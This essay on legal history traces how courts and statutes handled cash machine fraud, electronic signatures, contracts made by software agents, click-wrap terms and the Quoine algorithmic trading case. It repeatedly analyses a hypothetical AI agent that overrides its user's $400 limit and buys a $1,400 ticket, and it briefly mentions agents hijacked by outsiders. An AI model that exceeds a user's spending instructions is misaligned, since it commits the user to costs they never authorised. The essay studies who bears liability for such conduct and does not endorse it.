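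These disputes continued for years. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Justice, in one case at least* (2008) describes the prosecution of Jane Badger, a police employee who had complained to the online bank Egg about withdrawals she did not recognise. A Birmingham judge found that she had no case to answer. According to Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case*, Alain Job sued but failed to recover £2,100 because the judge accepted log printouts as proof that the machines had read his real card, although the card no longer existed. Judd had won in New York in 1980 despite similar evidence.

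British bankers had warned that refunding every complaint would bring an avalanche of false claims. Anderson's 1994 paper *Liability and Computer Security* cites an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. The British banks did adopt a voluntary code that accepted the burden of proof, and according to Anderson's *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*, they capped customers' liability for cash machine withdrawals at £50. But he complained that in practice a bank treated its burden as met once it had stated that its computers were working and that it knew of no fraud at that time and place.

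### Did the liability rule change what banks spent?

Anderson argued in his 1993 paper that the American rule, which made banks pay for fraud, encouraged them to develop cryptography and video cameras. British banks did not have to pay, and he argued that their habit of denying everything tempted staff to steal, since nobody would believe the victim. Economists and security engineers often cite him for a stronger claim that the paper does not make, that American banks spent less on security than British banks and suffered less fraud.

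The claim about spending comes from the 1994 paper and rests on one kind of equipment, the hardware security module. This is a sealed computer that handles PINs so that the bank's own programmers cannot read them. Anderson found that British banks used these modules while most American banks relied on ordinary software. His figures for the United States came from salesmen, who reported about 300 installations by late 1990, although at least 1,000 banks ran their own processing. He gave no comparable count for Britain. The Halifax only partly fits this pattern, since it bought a module in 1987 but still used software for at least some of its own customers' transactions.

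Modules are also only part of the cost of security. Anderson mentioned that banks in New York and Los Angeles used cameras to resolve disputes, but he did not add up what they spent on cameras, investigators or refunds. His explanation for the British purchases is plausible. A British bank could point to its module in a dispute with a customer, whereas an American bank had to pay the customer anyway, so it gained only the actual protection, which it judged not worth the price.

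In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson made a stronger claim, that American banks suffered "much less fraud" and spent their smaller budgets more effectively. He cited his earlier survey, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, but it contains no total for cash machine fraud in either country. Its material came from former bank employees, criminals and people with claims against the banks. Such sources help explain how thefts happen, but they are a poor basis for comparing two countries. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that the lower American spending still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them.

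The evidence on how banks treated complaints is much better. The Halifax left up to 200 disputes unexamined because it could refuse them, while an American bank had to investigate and give its reasons in writing. That difference seems likely to have reduced fraud, but this remains unproven.

Anderson was also wrong to say that the Federal Reserve made its rules after Judd's victory. It published its first draft in December 1978, more than a year before the disputed withdrawals. His 1994 prediction about British courts has held up better. He expected judges to get the first few cases on a new technology wrong, because prosecutors would win against badly defended customers until a well-defended one beat them. Munden's conviction and later acquittal fit that prediction.

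### The dates

American customers began using cash machines in 1969. The first reported ruling, on McEvans's deposit, came in 1978, and the first on a disputed withdrawal appears to be *Judd*, in November 1980. By then Congress had settled who pays for a thief's withdrawals, in the liability section that took effect in February 1979.

Barclays opened its first cash machine in north London in 1967, but British bank customers had no general rule of this kind until the Payment Services Regulations of 2009.

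## Electronic signatures and contracts made by software, 1995 to 2014

Congress decided who pays for a thief's cash machine withdrawals before any American court had ruled on such a case. Lawmakers also acted early in the late 1990s, when companies began letting software agree to purchases that no person checked. By October 2000 a federal statute covered contracts made by "electronic agents", although few people seem to have gone to court over such a contract by then.

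Most of this software was simple. For example, when a part ran low, a car maker's computer sent an order to the supplier's computer, which confirmed it and arranged the shipment. The two companies had usually signed a contract governing these orders beforehand. Legal scholars wanted to know what would happen when a machine dealt with a stranger and no such contract existed.

### What scholars expected

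In *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, Allen and Widdison (1996) imagined a widget seller whose computer has worked out its own pricing formula from experience. A buyer who has never dealt with the seller asks the price and places an order. The computer accepts, ships the widgets and debits the buyer's account, and the seller never learns of the sale.

The buyer clearly meant to buy, but it is harder to show that the seller meant to sell. Contract law looks for an intention to be bound, judged from words and conduct. The seller did not know about the sale, and the computer cannot supply the intention because the law does not allow a computer to be a party to a contract. One could argue that the program embodies the seller's intention. That works for a vending machine but not for a computer that has rewritten its own pricing rule. Allen and Widdison concluded that the deal would be unenforceable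 under strict doctrine. They thought this made no commercial sense, since the buyer might neither know nor care how the computer set its price.

Allen and Widdison considered several remedies. The law could treat the computer as a legal person, as it treats companies and, for some purposes, ships. But somebody would have to register each computer so that traders knew which one they were dealing with, and traders willing to do that could sign a contract with each other instead. The law could also treat the computer as a tool, like a fax machine, so that everything it sent counted as its owner's words. Allen and Widdison found this too harsh on owners, because when a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, its owner did not intend to sell them at that price.

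They thought courts would respond by relaxing the rule on intention. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound, and on this view so is a trader who makes a computer available for deals. In the longer run they expected growing pressure to treat computers as legal persons. One of their examples was *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, the Kansas insurance case, but they misreported its facts. They wrote that the local agent had warned the company about the accident and that the clerks had no way to enter it, but in the court's account the agent never mentioned the accident.

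The Canadian law professor Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, rejected legal personhood for software and preferred agency law, the rules for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Under agency law, the user's $400 limit can affect whether the user is bound to buy the $1,400 ticket, but it can't if the software is treated as a mere tool.

### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's legislature acted first, and it tried to settle the narrower question of how to sign an electronic document. The Utah Digital Signature Act became law on March 9, 1995. Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities* describes the Act as relying on public-key encryption. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code that fits only one document, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. A certification authority vouches that the public key belongs to the signer.

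According to the Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*, Utah was the first place in the world with a digital signature law, and governments including Oregon, Chile and Germany used it as a model. But Utah had no licensed certification authority until November 19, 1997, according to Jueneman's *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust* (1997). The system never caught on. When a state senator proposed repealing the law, the blog post *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) did not object, because nobody was using it. The repeal took effect on May 1, 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

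### The two American statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute, which has no force until a state passes it. It allows any technology for signatures, so a typed name, a recorded voice or a click on "I agree" can count if the person meant it as a signature. Gabriel's *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) counted 23 states that had adopted it by December 2000, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York now has.

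UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without an individual's review. Three of its sections matter most for AI agents. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove "in any manner". Section 10 covers changes and errors. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

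In their published comments, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. But they also thought software might gain the ability "to act autonomously, and not just automatically" while the statute was still in force, and they quoted Allen and Widdison on what such software could do. They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but they did not say what a court should decide.

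Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN, in June 2000, and most of it took effect on October 1. Under the act, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* does not explain when an action is attributable. States may replace the federal rules with UETA or with their own rules, but the latter may not favour a particular technology, as Utah's had.

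### The $1,400 ticket under these statutes

The airline's website and the user's AI agent are both electronic agents, and no person reviewed the order. Section 14 therefore rules out the simplest defence, that no contract can exist because no human agreed to this ticket at the time. According to the drafters, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

The airline must then show under section 9 that the order was the user's act. It can point to the user's login and card, and to the drafters' introduction, where they wrote that a machine's actions "will bind the user of the machine". The user can cite the examples in the drafters' comments, in which an employee orders goods with authority and a computer orders them "within particular parameters". Neither example covers an order that breaks the buyer's own limit. The drafters also wrote that section 9 does not change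 the existing rules on attribution, so the judge must still decide whether to treat the agent as a tool or like a human representative.

The drafters attributed an electronic record to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 one business usually did both. Today the user operates the agent, but a provider such as OpenAI has programmed it. A court would probably still attribute a flight booking to the user, who wanted to fly and whose name is on the ticket, but the wording allows an argument that it should be attributed to the provider.

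Section 10 applies only to a change or error in a transmission between the parties. The comments give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own computer changes the order to 1,000. The user could say that the agent changed a $400 instruction in the same way. The airline would reply that nobody sent it the $400 instruction and that it received exactly the order the agent composed. The airline's reading seems stronger, because the agent chose the wrong ticket and transmitted that choice correctly.

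Even if section 10 applies, it does little for this user. It lets individuals cancel a transaction after making a mistake on another party's website if the site gave them no chance to catch or correct it, and if they report it promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. The drafters limited this right to human error and left software errors to the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect an error.

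| What went wrong | Result under section 10 |
|---|---|
| The user types 14 seats instead of 1, and the airline's site offers no chance to correct it | The user may cancel after prompt notice |
| The user makes the same slip, but the site showed a confirmation page | General law of mistake |
| The AI agent buys the $1,400 ticket | General law of mistake |
| The airline had agreed with the user to check orders for errors, skipped the check and would have caught this one | The user may cancel |

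A traveller who presses the wrong key can therefore have more protection than one whose software makes the wrong choice. The difference would not affect most travellers, because the rule does not apply to a site with a confirmation page. Section 10's one benefit to the user is that the airline cannot use its terms to exclude the law of mistake.

Under the comments, a person can escape an electronic signature by proving fraud or forgery, but the comments do not cover a hijacked agent, meaning software that an outsider has tricked. The software vendor TinyFish reports on its blog that a memorandum to the drafters proposed defences for hijacking, malfunction and "unpredictable operation". If so, the drafters left them out of the statute.

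### What people went to court about

The early lawsuits were mostly about whether a human had signed. The statute of frauds, an old rule, requires a signed document for some contracts, including sales of land and larger sales of goods.

In *Shattuck v. Klotzbach* (Murphy, 2001), a buyer and the owners of a house in Marion, Massachusetts, had cancelled a signed agreement and then agreed by e-mail on a new price of $1,825,000. When the buyer sued to enforce the deal, the owners argued that nobody had signed the e-mails. Judge Murphy noted that courts had long accepted telegrams as signed, and thought a typed name on an e-mail was better evidence of intention than a name on a telegram, because the sender types it personally. He refused to dismiss the case, but this was a preliminary ruling and did not give the buyer the house. He did not mention E-SIGN, which had been in force for months when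 the parties exchanged the e-mails. The New York judge in Dorothy Judd's cash machine case had also overlooked a federal statute.

A year later the federal appeals court in Chicago decided a dispute over Wonder World Aquarium, a toy fish tank filled with gel. In June 1996 Hasbro had changed the formula for the gel powder so that each packet needed less clay. Its supplier, Cloud, used the leftover clay to make about 1.8 million extra packets without a new purchase order. Hasbro's buyer discussed the larger quantities in e-mails, but the toy stopped selling and Hasbro refused to pay. Cloud sued for more than $600,000.

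Posner (2002), in *Cloud Corporation v. Hasbro, Inc*, wrote that E-SIGN would have settled the signature question if Hasbro had sent the e-mails after 2000. The statute did not apply to e-mails from 1996, so he applied the older law and held that the sender's name on an e-mail was a sufficient signature. The ruling did not depend on that point alone, since Hasbro had also failed to object in time to Cloud's written confirmation. Posner acknowledged that another federal appeals court had leaned the other way earlier that year, so courts had not settled the question by 2002, and Congress had settled it only for later deals. Similarly, a statute on AI agents passed in 2027 would probably leave courts to decide disputes over 2026 purchases under the old rules, perhaps six years after the purchases, as with Hasbro's e-mails.

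After courts accepted electronic signatures, people began to deny having made them. In Ruiz v. Moss Bros. (2014), a car dealer tried to send an employee's claim to private arbitration, relying on an agreement with his electronic signature that he did not remember signing. The company's manager asserted that he had signed it, but did not adequately explain how she knew that nobody else could have put his name there. The California appeals court applied the state's version of section 9 and held that the dealer had not proved the signature was his act. An airline could have the same trouble if its records show only which account made a purchase.

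The nearest case to a software agent exceeding its instructions is a Colorado dispute over a settlement that an administrative employee e-mailed. *E-SIGN Prevents Enforcement of Emailed Contract Terms*, on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses the dispute. Its commentary argues that the court should have applied UETA and asked whether she was acting for the company, which is a question of fact and usually needs a trial.

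### A passenger called "still unknown"

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in October 2012, in case X ZR 37/12, without a statute on electronic agents. A man booked flights online for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen. He typed the German for "still unknown" in the boxes for the second passenger's name. The airline's computer accepted this as a name, confirmed the booking and charged him for two seats. When he later supplied a real name, the airline refused to change the booking, and he claimed compensation for denied boarding.

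The court held that the company using a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system. Their meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand them, not on how the software processes them. A human would have seen that the man had not named anybody, and the booking page had warned that names could not be changed later. The court therefore found that there was no contract for the second seat and rejected the man's claim.

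This reasoning helps the airline in the case of the $1,400 ticket, because a human reading the order would have seen an ordinary request for an ordinary fare. It would help the user instead if the agent had entered the $400 limit in a comment box that the airline's software ignored.

### How good the predictions were

Allen and Widdison correctly predicted that the law would enforce contracts made by software, but they expected judges to relax the rule on intention, and legislatures did it first. The drafters of UETA adopted something close to the remedy Allen and Widdison had favoured, inferring a general intention from a person's use of the machine. But they combined it with the idea of the computer as a tool, which Allen and Widdison had criticised as inflexible. The German court, with no such statute, also looked to the person behind the machine.

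Computers did not gain legal personhood, and the business reasons against it in the 1996 article still look sound. Kerr's preference for agency law did not prevail either, and Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) was still urging courts to treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. In England the old puzzle remained, at least in theory. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) took the view that two computers dealing directly, outside any agreed framework, technically could not make a contract.

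The scholars were worst at predicting what people would sue about. They focused on the machine's intention, while the parties argued over who had typed a name. Companies had avoided the harder problem by signing contracts before they connected their computers, and most programs did what their owners had told them to do. The harder problem received attention later. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs trade in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020, and the UN's trade law commission addressed unexpected actions by software in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. The lack of American rulings on attribution before then is weak evidence that judges will find the question easy.

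### The dates

Online shops opened to the American public in about 1995. The first ruling on an e-mail signature that Posner could cite in support was *Shattuck*, in December 2001. By then Congress had settled, in the statute that took effect on October 1, 2000, that a contract can be binding when it is made by software or signed electronically. By 2014, neither Congress nor the appeals courts had settled whether a buyer is bound when software goes beyond its instructions.

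## Click-wrap terms, 1996 to 2025

The E-SIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid but left open which terms a buyer accepts with a click. Few buyers open the pages of conditions in online shops, and judges had to decide when those conditions bind a buyer, one website at a time and without a statute to guide them. In the dispute over the $1,400 plane ticket, these terms include the no-refund condition and any arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge.

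Arbitration is also the reason there are so many rulings. A customer sues over an unwanted charge or a breach of privacy, the company replies that its terms require arbitration, and the judge must first decide whether the customer agreed to the terms. The Federal Arbitration Act lets a company that loses this argument appeal without waiting for a trial. The leading appeals from 2002 to 2025 all began that way, so they mostly concern screens that a trial judge had already found inadequate.

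### Licences inside the box

The practice began with boxed software. A shrink-wrap licence, named after the plastic film around the box, sets terms that the buyer supposedly accepts by opening the package or using the product. In 1991 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to enforce one in *Step-Saver v. Wyse*. The buyer, a company, had agreed to the purchase by telephone before the box arrived with a licence printed on it. According to *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of California rulings, the court treated the licence as a proposal for new terms, which the buyer had never accepted.

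The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, took the opposite view in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the discs to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. A licence in the package restricted the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994 and sold the listings online for less than ProCD's business price. The trial judge ruled for Zeidenberg because the terms were not on the outside of the box, reasoning that nobody can agree to hidden terms.

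Judge Easterbrook disagreed. The outside of the box mentioned a licence, the buyer had a right to return the software for a refund, and the program displayed the terms and would not run until the user accepted them. He reasoned that a seller may decide what counts as acceptance, and that Zeidenberg had done what ProCD asked. He noted that people often pay before they get the detailed terms, giving plane tickets as one example. The traveller pays, receives the detailed conditions with the ticket, and can reject them by cancelling the reservation or accept them by flying. Easterbrook considered *Step-Saver* different because it involved two companies that had exchanged conflicting forms.

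This reasoning relies on the refund, which may not have existed. *Getting a Bad Wrap* cites a 2004 interview in which the lawyer David Austin claimed that testimony by ProCD's president had revealed that there was no actual return policy. Easterbrook's comparison also fits non-refundable tickets poorly, since a traveller cannot reject the conditions without losing the fare.

### From "I agree" to "Download"

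Hotmail, a free e-mail service, required subscribers to accept terms that prohibited spam. In 1997 it discovered that several businesses were sending spam with false Hotmail return addresses and had opened Hotmail accounts to collect the replies. Hundreds of thousands of complaints and undeliverable messages reached its computers. In *Hotmail Corporation v. Van$ Money Pie Inc* (1998), a federal judge in the Northern District of California granted Hotmail a preliminary injunction, partly because the senders had probably broken the terms.

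The case-law website Internet Library describes this as apparently the first ruling on click-wrap terms, and reports that the defendants had clicked "I agree". It is a weak precedent because the ruling was preliminary, the defendants were spammers, and the judge, in the finding on the contract, wrote only that they had agreed to the terms and did not discuss what they had seen or clicked.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Intellectual Property and Technology Practice News* (2002) identifies *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation* (2002) as the first federal appeals ruling on forming a contract online. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided the case. Netscape offered a free program called SmartDownload on a page with a "Download" button. Visitors had to scroll down to see a line asking them to review and agree to the licence. When users sued Netscape for allegedly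 monitoring their downloads, the company tried to send them to arbitration under that licence.

Netscape argued that a careful visitor would have looked further down the page. Judge Sotomayor, who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, saw no reason to assume that people scroll down just because there is more to see. Someone who signs a paper contract without reading it is usually bound by its terms, but she held that this rule does not cover terms that a buyer has no reason to know exist. She distinguished *ProCD* because the licence had appeared on Zeidenberg's screen every time he ran the program. The Netscape users had also installed a second program after clicking "Yes" to its full licence, and they did not dispute that they had accepted that licence.

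Sotomayor wrote that online contracts need reasonably conspicuous notice that terms exist and an unambiguous sign that the buyer agrees to them, and other courts built on that standard.

### The test and the labels

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted the same approach in 2014 in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*. The Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) contains the version that judges now quote. Unless the company can show that the buyer actually knew about the terms, they bind the buyer only if:

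1. the website provides reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and
2. the buyer takes some action, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that unambiguously shows agreement.

The notice must be clear enough for a court to assume that a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen it.

Lawyers also sort websites into types, all named after shrink-wrap. The table follows the definitions in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025).

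| Type | How the buyer supposedly agrees | What courts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll-wrap | Scrolls through all the terms, then clicks to agree | Enforce the terms |
| Click-wrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button marked "I agree" | Enforce the terms |
| Sign-in-wrap | Clicks an ordinary button such as "Register", near a notice with a link to the terms | Depends on the screen |
| Browse-wrap | Uses the website | Refuse to enforce them |

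The labels settle only the easy cases. *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, favors abandoning them and points out that the court's definitions have changed since 2014. Most of the litigation now concerns sign-in-wraps, where the label doesn't determine the outcome and the judge has to study the screen.

### Two screens compared

In October 2014 Spencer Meyer registered for Uber on a Samsung phone. He took ten rides and then sued, alleging that the app fixed prices illegally. He said he had never noticed Uber's terms. The trial judge refused to send him to arbitration, but the Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017).

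The plaintiffs in *Berman* had visited websites that offered free samples and gift cards. The operator, a marketing company called Fluent, collected their details, and they later sued over unwanted sales calls and text messages. The Ninth Circuit refused to send them to arbitration.

| | Uber's payment screen | Fluent's web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "By creating an Uber account, you agree to" the terms | "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" |
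| Lettering | Small, but dark on a white background | Tiny, grey and barely legible |
| Link to the terms | Blue and underlined | Underlined, in the same grey |
| Rest of the screen | Uncluttered, and visible without scrolling | Larger text that drew attention away |
| Button | "Register", just above the notice | Large and green, inviting the user to continue |
| Conspicuous notice? | Yes | No |
| Clear agreement? | Yes | No |

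In *Meyer v. Uber*, Judge Chin held that Uber's terms bound Meyer even though he had not noticed them. The notice was next to the button and appeared as Meyer was signing up for a service he expected to keep using, and Chin thought that a reasonable smartphone user knows that blue, underlined text is a link. Chin accepted that many users would not bother to read the terms, but he considered that their own choice.

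Unlike Uber's notice, Fluent's mentioned mandatory arbitration. Judge Watford found this irrelevant because the visitors had not agreed to any of the terms. He wrote that clicking a button counts as agreement only if the website explains that it does. Fluent could have fixed this second defect by stating in one sentence that anyone who clicked "Continue" agreed to the terms.

An airline that puts "By clicking Buy, you agree to our conditions of carriage" directly above its "Buy" button, with the link in blue, would very probably bind a human customer to those conditions. It would have trouble enforcing them if it instead put "Conditions apply" in pale grey at the foot of the page.

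### Where small differences decide the case

The screens in *Chabolla* fell between those two. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. It cost $39 for the first month and $79 a month afterwards. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued after the charges resumed. She had clicked a button on each of three screens that carried a notice about the terms.

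In Chabolla v. ClassPass (9th Cir. 2025), a customer signed up through three screens, each with a notice about the terms of use. The first notice correctly stated that clicking "Continue" meant agreement, but it appeared below a separate button for Facebook users, where a customer entering an e-mail address had no reason to look. The second notice read "By signing up you agree", but the only button was labeled "Continue". The third read "I agree to the Terms of Use" and appeared below a question about gift cards and above a button labeled "Redeem now". Judge Mendoza, writing for the majority, ruled that none of the notices was adequate, individually or together. Judge Bybee dissented, reasoning that the customer had received three notices and agreed each time.

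The ClassPass ruling is hard to reconcile with *Meyer*, since both courts were applying California law. Uber's notice also failed to match its button. The notice referred to "creating" an account and the button read "Register", but Judge Chin thought the mismatch harmless because the notice and button were so close together. One difference is that Meyer had plainly opened an account, whereas ClassPass advertised "no commitments" and did not ask for a password. But ordinary users seem unlikely to see much difference.

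ClassPass asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the law had never required "magic words" such as "sign up", according to Crowell's *ClassPass’ Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements*. In April 2025, another Ninth Circuit panel refused to enforce the terms of JustAnswer, a question-and-answer website. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that one of the judges wrote separately to urge the court to revisit its earlier rulings and find a "more sensical approach". The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, had been more lenient that year towards the streaming service CuriosityStream. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) attributes the difference largely to how each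 sign-up screen looked.

ClassPass won in April 2026 with similar screens. A customer named Blackburn, who had joined through Facebook in 2019, sued over credits she could not use. Judge Orrick, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, sent her to arbitration. He distinguished *Chabolla* partly because Blackburn had logged in with an account and partly because the words "Sign up" appeared at the top of her first screen. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that her notice referred to people who "sign up with Facebook" while the button read "Continue with Facebook", the kind of mismatch that had lost the company its case a year earlier.

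The blog post also makes the more basic criticism that judges keep deciding what a reasonable user would notice, yet Orrick cited no evidence about what users do notice. Bybee had warned in his dissent that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". *From Click to Contract* (Butler, White and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless finds a consistent rule in recent decisions from four federal appeals courts and the California appeals courts. The courts do word the test consistently, but the outcomes are less predictable, at least for sign-in-wraps.

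### How often courts enforce the terms

Ironclad's *Clickwrap Litigation Trends Report* found that courts upheld 66% of the online agreements of all types that came before them in 2021. The figure is a poor guide to any single type because it combines click-wraps, which courts nearly always enforce, with browse-wraps, which they usually don't. It also covers only disputes that reached a judge, and it predates *Berman* and *Chabolla*. Ironclad sells contract software, so it has a commercial reason to stress that a third of agreements fail, mostly because of bad screen design.

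*Getting a Bad Wrap* examined California state and federal trial court rulings from 2014 to 2024 and found that judges generally deferred to sellers, though they used several different standards for notice. *Searching for the Common Law* describes a more systematic method, in which the team restating American consumer contract law collected and coded all the rulings on each question, then measured how support for each rule had changed over time. A similar count of the sign-in-wrap rulings since 2022 would be a better starting point for a forecast than Ironclad's percentage.

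### When software does the clicking

Judges compare font sizes, colours and distances because these affect what a person notices. They matter much less to an AI agent that reads the text behind a web page, because it can find tiny grey print as easily as a headline. It would have found Netscape's notice below the "Download" button. An agent that works from pictures of the screen might have missed it, as people did. One that orders through a direct connection to the seller's computer might receive no notice at all.

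Suppose the airline's page gave clear notice of its terms and the agent clicked "Buy" on the $1,400 ticket. The judge could ask what a reasonable person would have noticed on that page, as if the user had been there. This approach is easy to apply and gives sellers a reason to keep their terms visible. However, the Ninth Circuit based its test on the general contract principle that a person's conduct counts as agreement only if they intend the conduct and have reason to know that the other side may take it as agreement. The user did not click "Buy" and never saw the notice explaining what the click meant.

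Testing whether the agent had notice would favour the airline even more. If notice means only that software could read the words, nearly any link would be enough, including the browse-wraps that courts have refused to enforce for years. A seller could hide its terms from people and still enforce them against anyone who shops through an agent. The Ninth Circuit said in *Berman* that a notice must suit the ordinary user, not the expert. That is a fair argument against judging a notice by what software can detect.

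The judge could also ask what the user knew when they sent the agent. Most people who have flown know that airlines have conditions, and the airline could extend Chin's remark about Meyer to argue that a user who sends software to the checkout has also chosen not to read them. But Chin was discussing a man who had the notice in front of him. Knowing that some terms will apply is also different from knowing that a particular click accepts them, and Fluent and ClassPass lost on that point.

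The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves a contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so it does not resolve this question. For online terms, ordinary contract law means the notice-and-assent test.

At least one appeals court has ruled on whether terms bound a company that used a much simpler kind of bot. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), which the Second Circuit cited in *Meyer*, Verio used an automated program to collect the contact details of people who had just registered internet addresses. Register.com, which held the records, attached its terms to each reply. Verio objected that the terms arrived only after the data. The court enforced them because Verio sent queries every day and admitted knowing the terms, so it did not matter what the program had noticed. The ruling could bind a business whose agent orders from the same supplier every week, but it is little help against a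 traveller whose agent visits an airline's website once.

The airline has another argument that doesn't depend on notice. Courts sometimes hold a person to an arbitration clause they never accepted if they took a direct benefit from the contract that contains it. Netscape made this argument against Christopher Specht, who had never used SmartDownload but ran a website from which its users downloaded files. The Second Circuit thought any benefit to him was too remote. A passenger who takes the flight gets a much more obvious benefit than Specht did, but one who refuses to fly does not.

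Agreement will also be harder to prove. The company that wants arbitration has to prove that the customer agreed, usually with screenshots. Uber's engineer could work out from company records when and how Meyer had registered, and therefore which screens he saw. An airline may know what its page looked like to people, but not what the agent received. The agent provider's records might show that, if it kept them.

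### The dates

Online shops opened to the American public in about 1995, and the first ruling on click-wrap terms appears to be *Hotmail*, in April 1998. By 2001, three years later, courts had settled that a click on "I agree" can bind a buyer. State appeals courts in New Jersey (1999) and Texas (2001) had enforced such terms, and none seems to have disagreed. Less explicit screens raised a harder question, and the notice-and-assent test for them was settled by 2014, sixteen years after *Hotmail*, when the Ninth Circuit joined the Second.

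Courts still disagree about how closely a notice must match the button beside it and whether several weak notices can add up to a good one. They are also still split between *Step-Saver* and *ProCD* on terms that arrive after the sale, though most have followed *ProCD*. These are all questions of state law, and California's highest court had not ruled on online contracts by 2022. It is also unsettled how the test applies when an AI agent clicks for a person who never saw the page.

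## Trading errors by algorithms, 2005 to 2023

On a financial exchange, programs on both sides of a deal can choose the prices and trade with each other in milliseconds, and their owners find out afterwards. Allen and Widdison had imagined a similar situation in 1996. The legal problem they raised came before the courts through trading because the losses were large enough to justify years of litigation, and three of the disputes went to a country's highest court.

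### The fault at Quoine

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the main trader there, and its chief technical officer estimated that it made about 98% of the standing offers that let others buy or sell at any time. A program copied prices from other exchanges and used them to post Quoine's offers.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped posting offers. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining offers.

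Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. On 19 April Quoine's system valued their accounts against the nearly empty list of offers, calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from B2C2, an English trading company. B2C2's software normally calculated prices from the twenty best offers on the exchange. When there were too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

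B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million. At the market price the ether would have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's system did not check the balance. At 6:15 the next morning Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued in May 2017, and in 2019 Judge Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court ruled in its favour in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*.

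Quoine appealed, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with Thorley that the cancellation was a breach of contract. They overturned only his finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

Quoine's own terms weakened its case by calling a filled order "irreversible". In March 2017 it had posted a risk statement on its website with a line saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five judges held that this line was not part of the contract because Quoine had told nobody that the terms had changed. Customers needed some reasonable way to find out, even though Quoine claimed a right in the contract to make changes without notice. The majority added that the line would not have covered these trades anyway, because both computers had worked as intended.

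### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main argument was mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side actually knew it. Judges can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. In 2005 the same court applied the first rule to an online shop that had advertised S$3,854 laser printers for S$66. It held the sales void because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

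Nobody at B2C2 knew about the ether sales when they happened, because software made them around midnight with no person involved. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where, it argued, any seller who heard a bid of 10 bitcoin per ether would have realised that something was wrong.

Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, called this test wholly artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without keeping a right to review each deal, so he saw no basis for giving them one afterwards. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Its conduct therefore followed from what its programmer had written, so Menon held that the programmer's state of mind was the relevant one.

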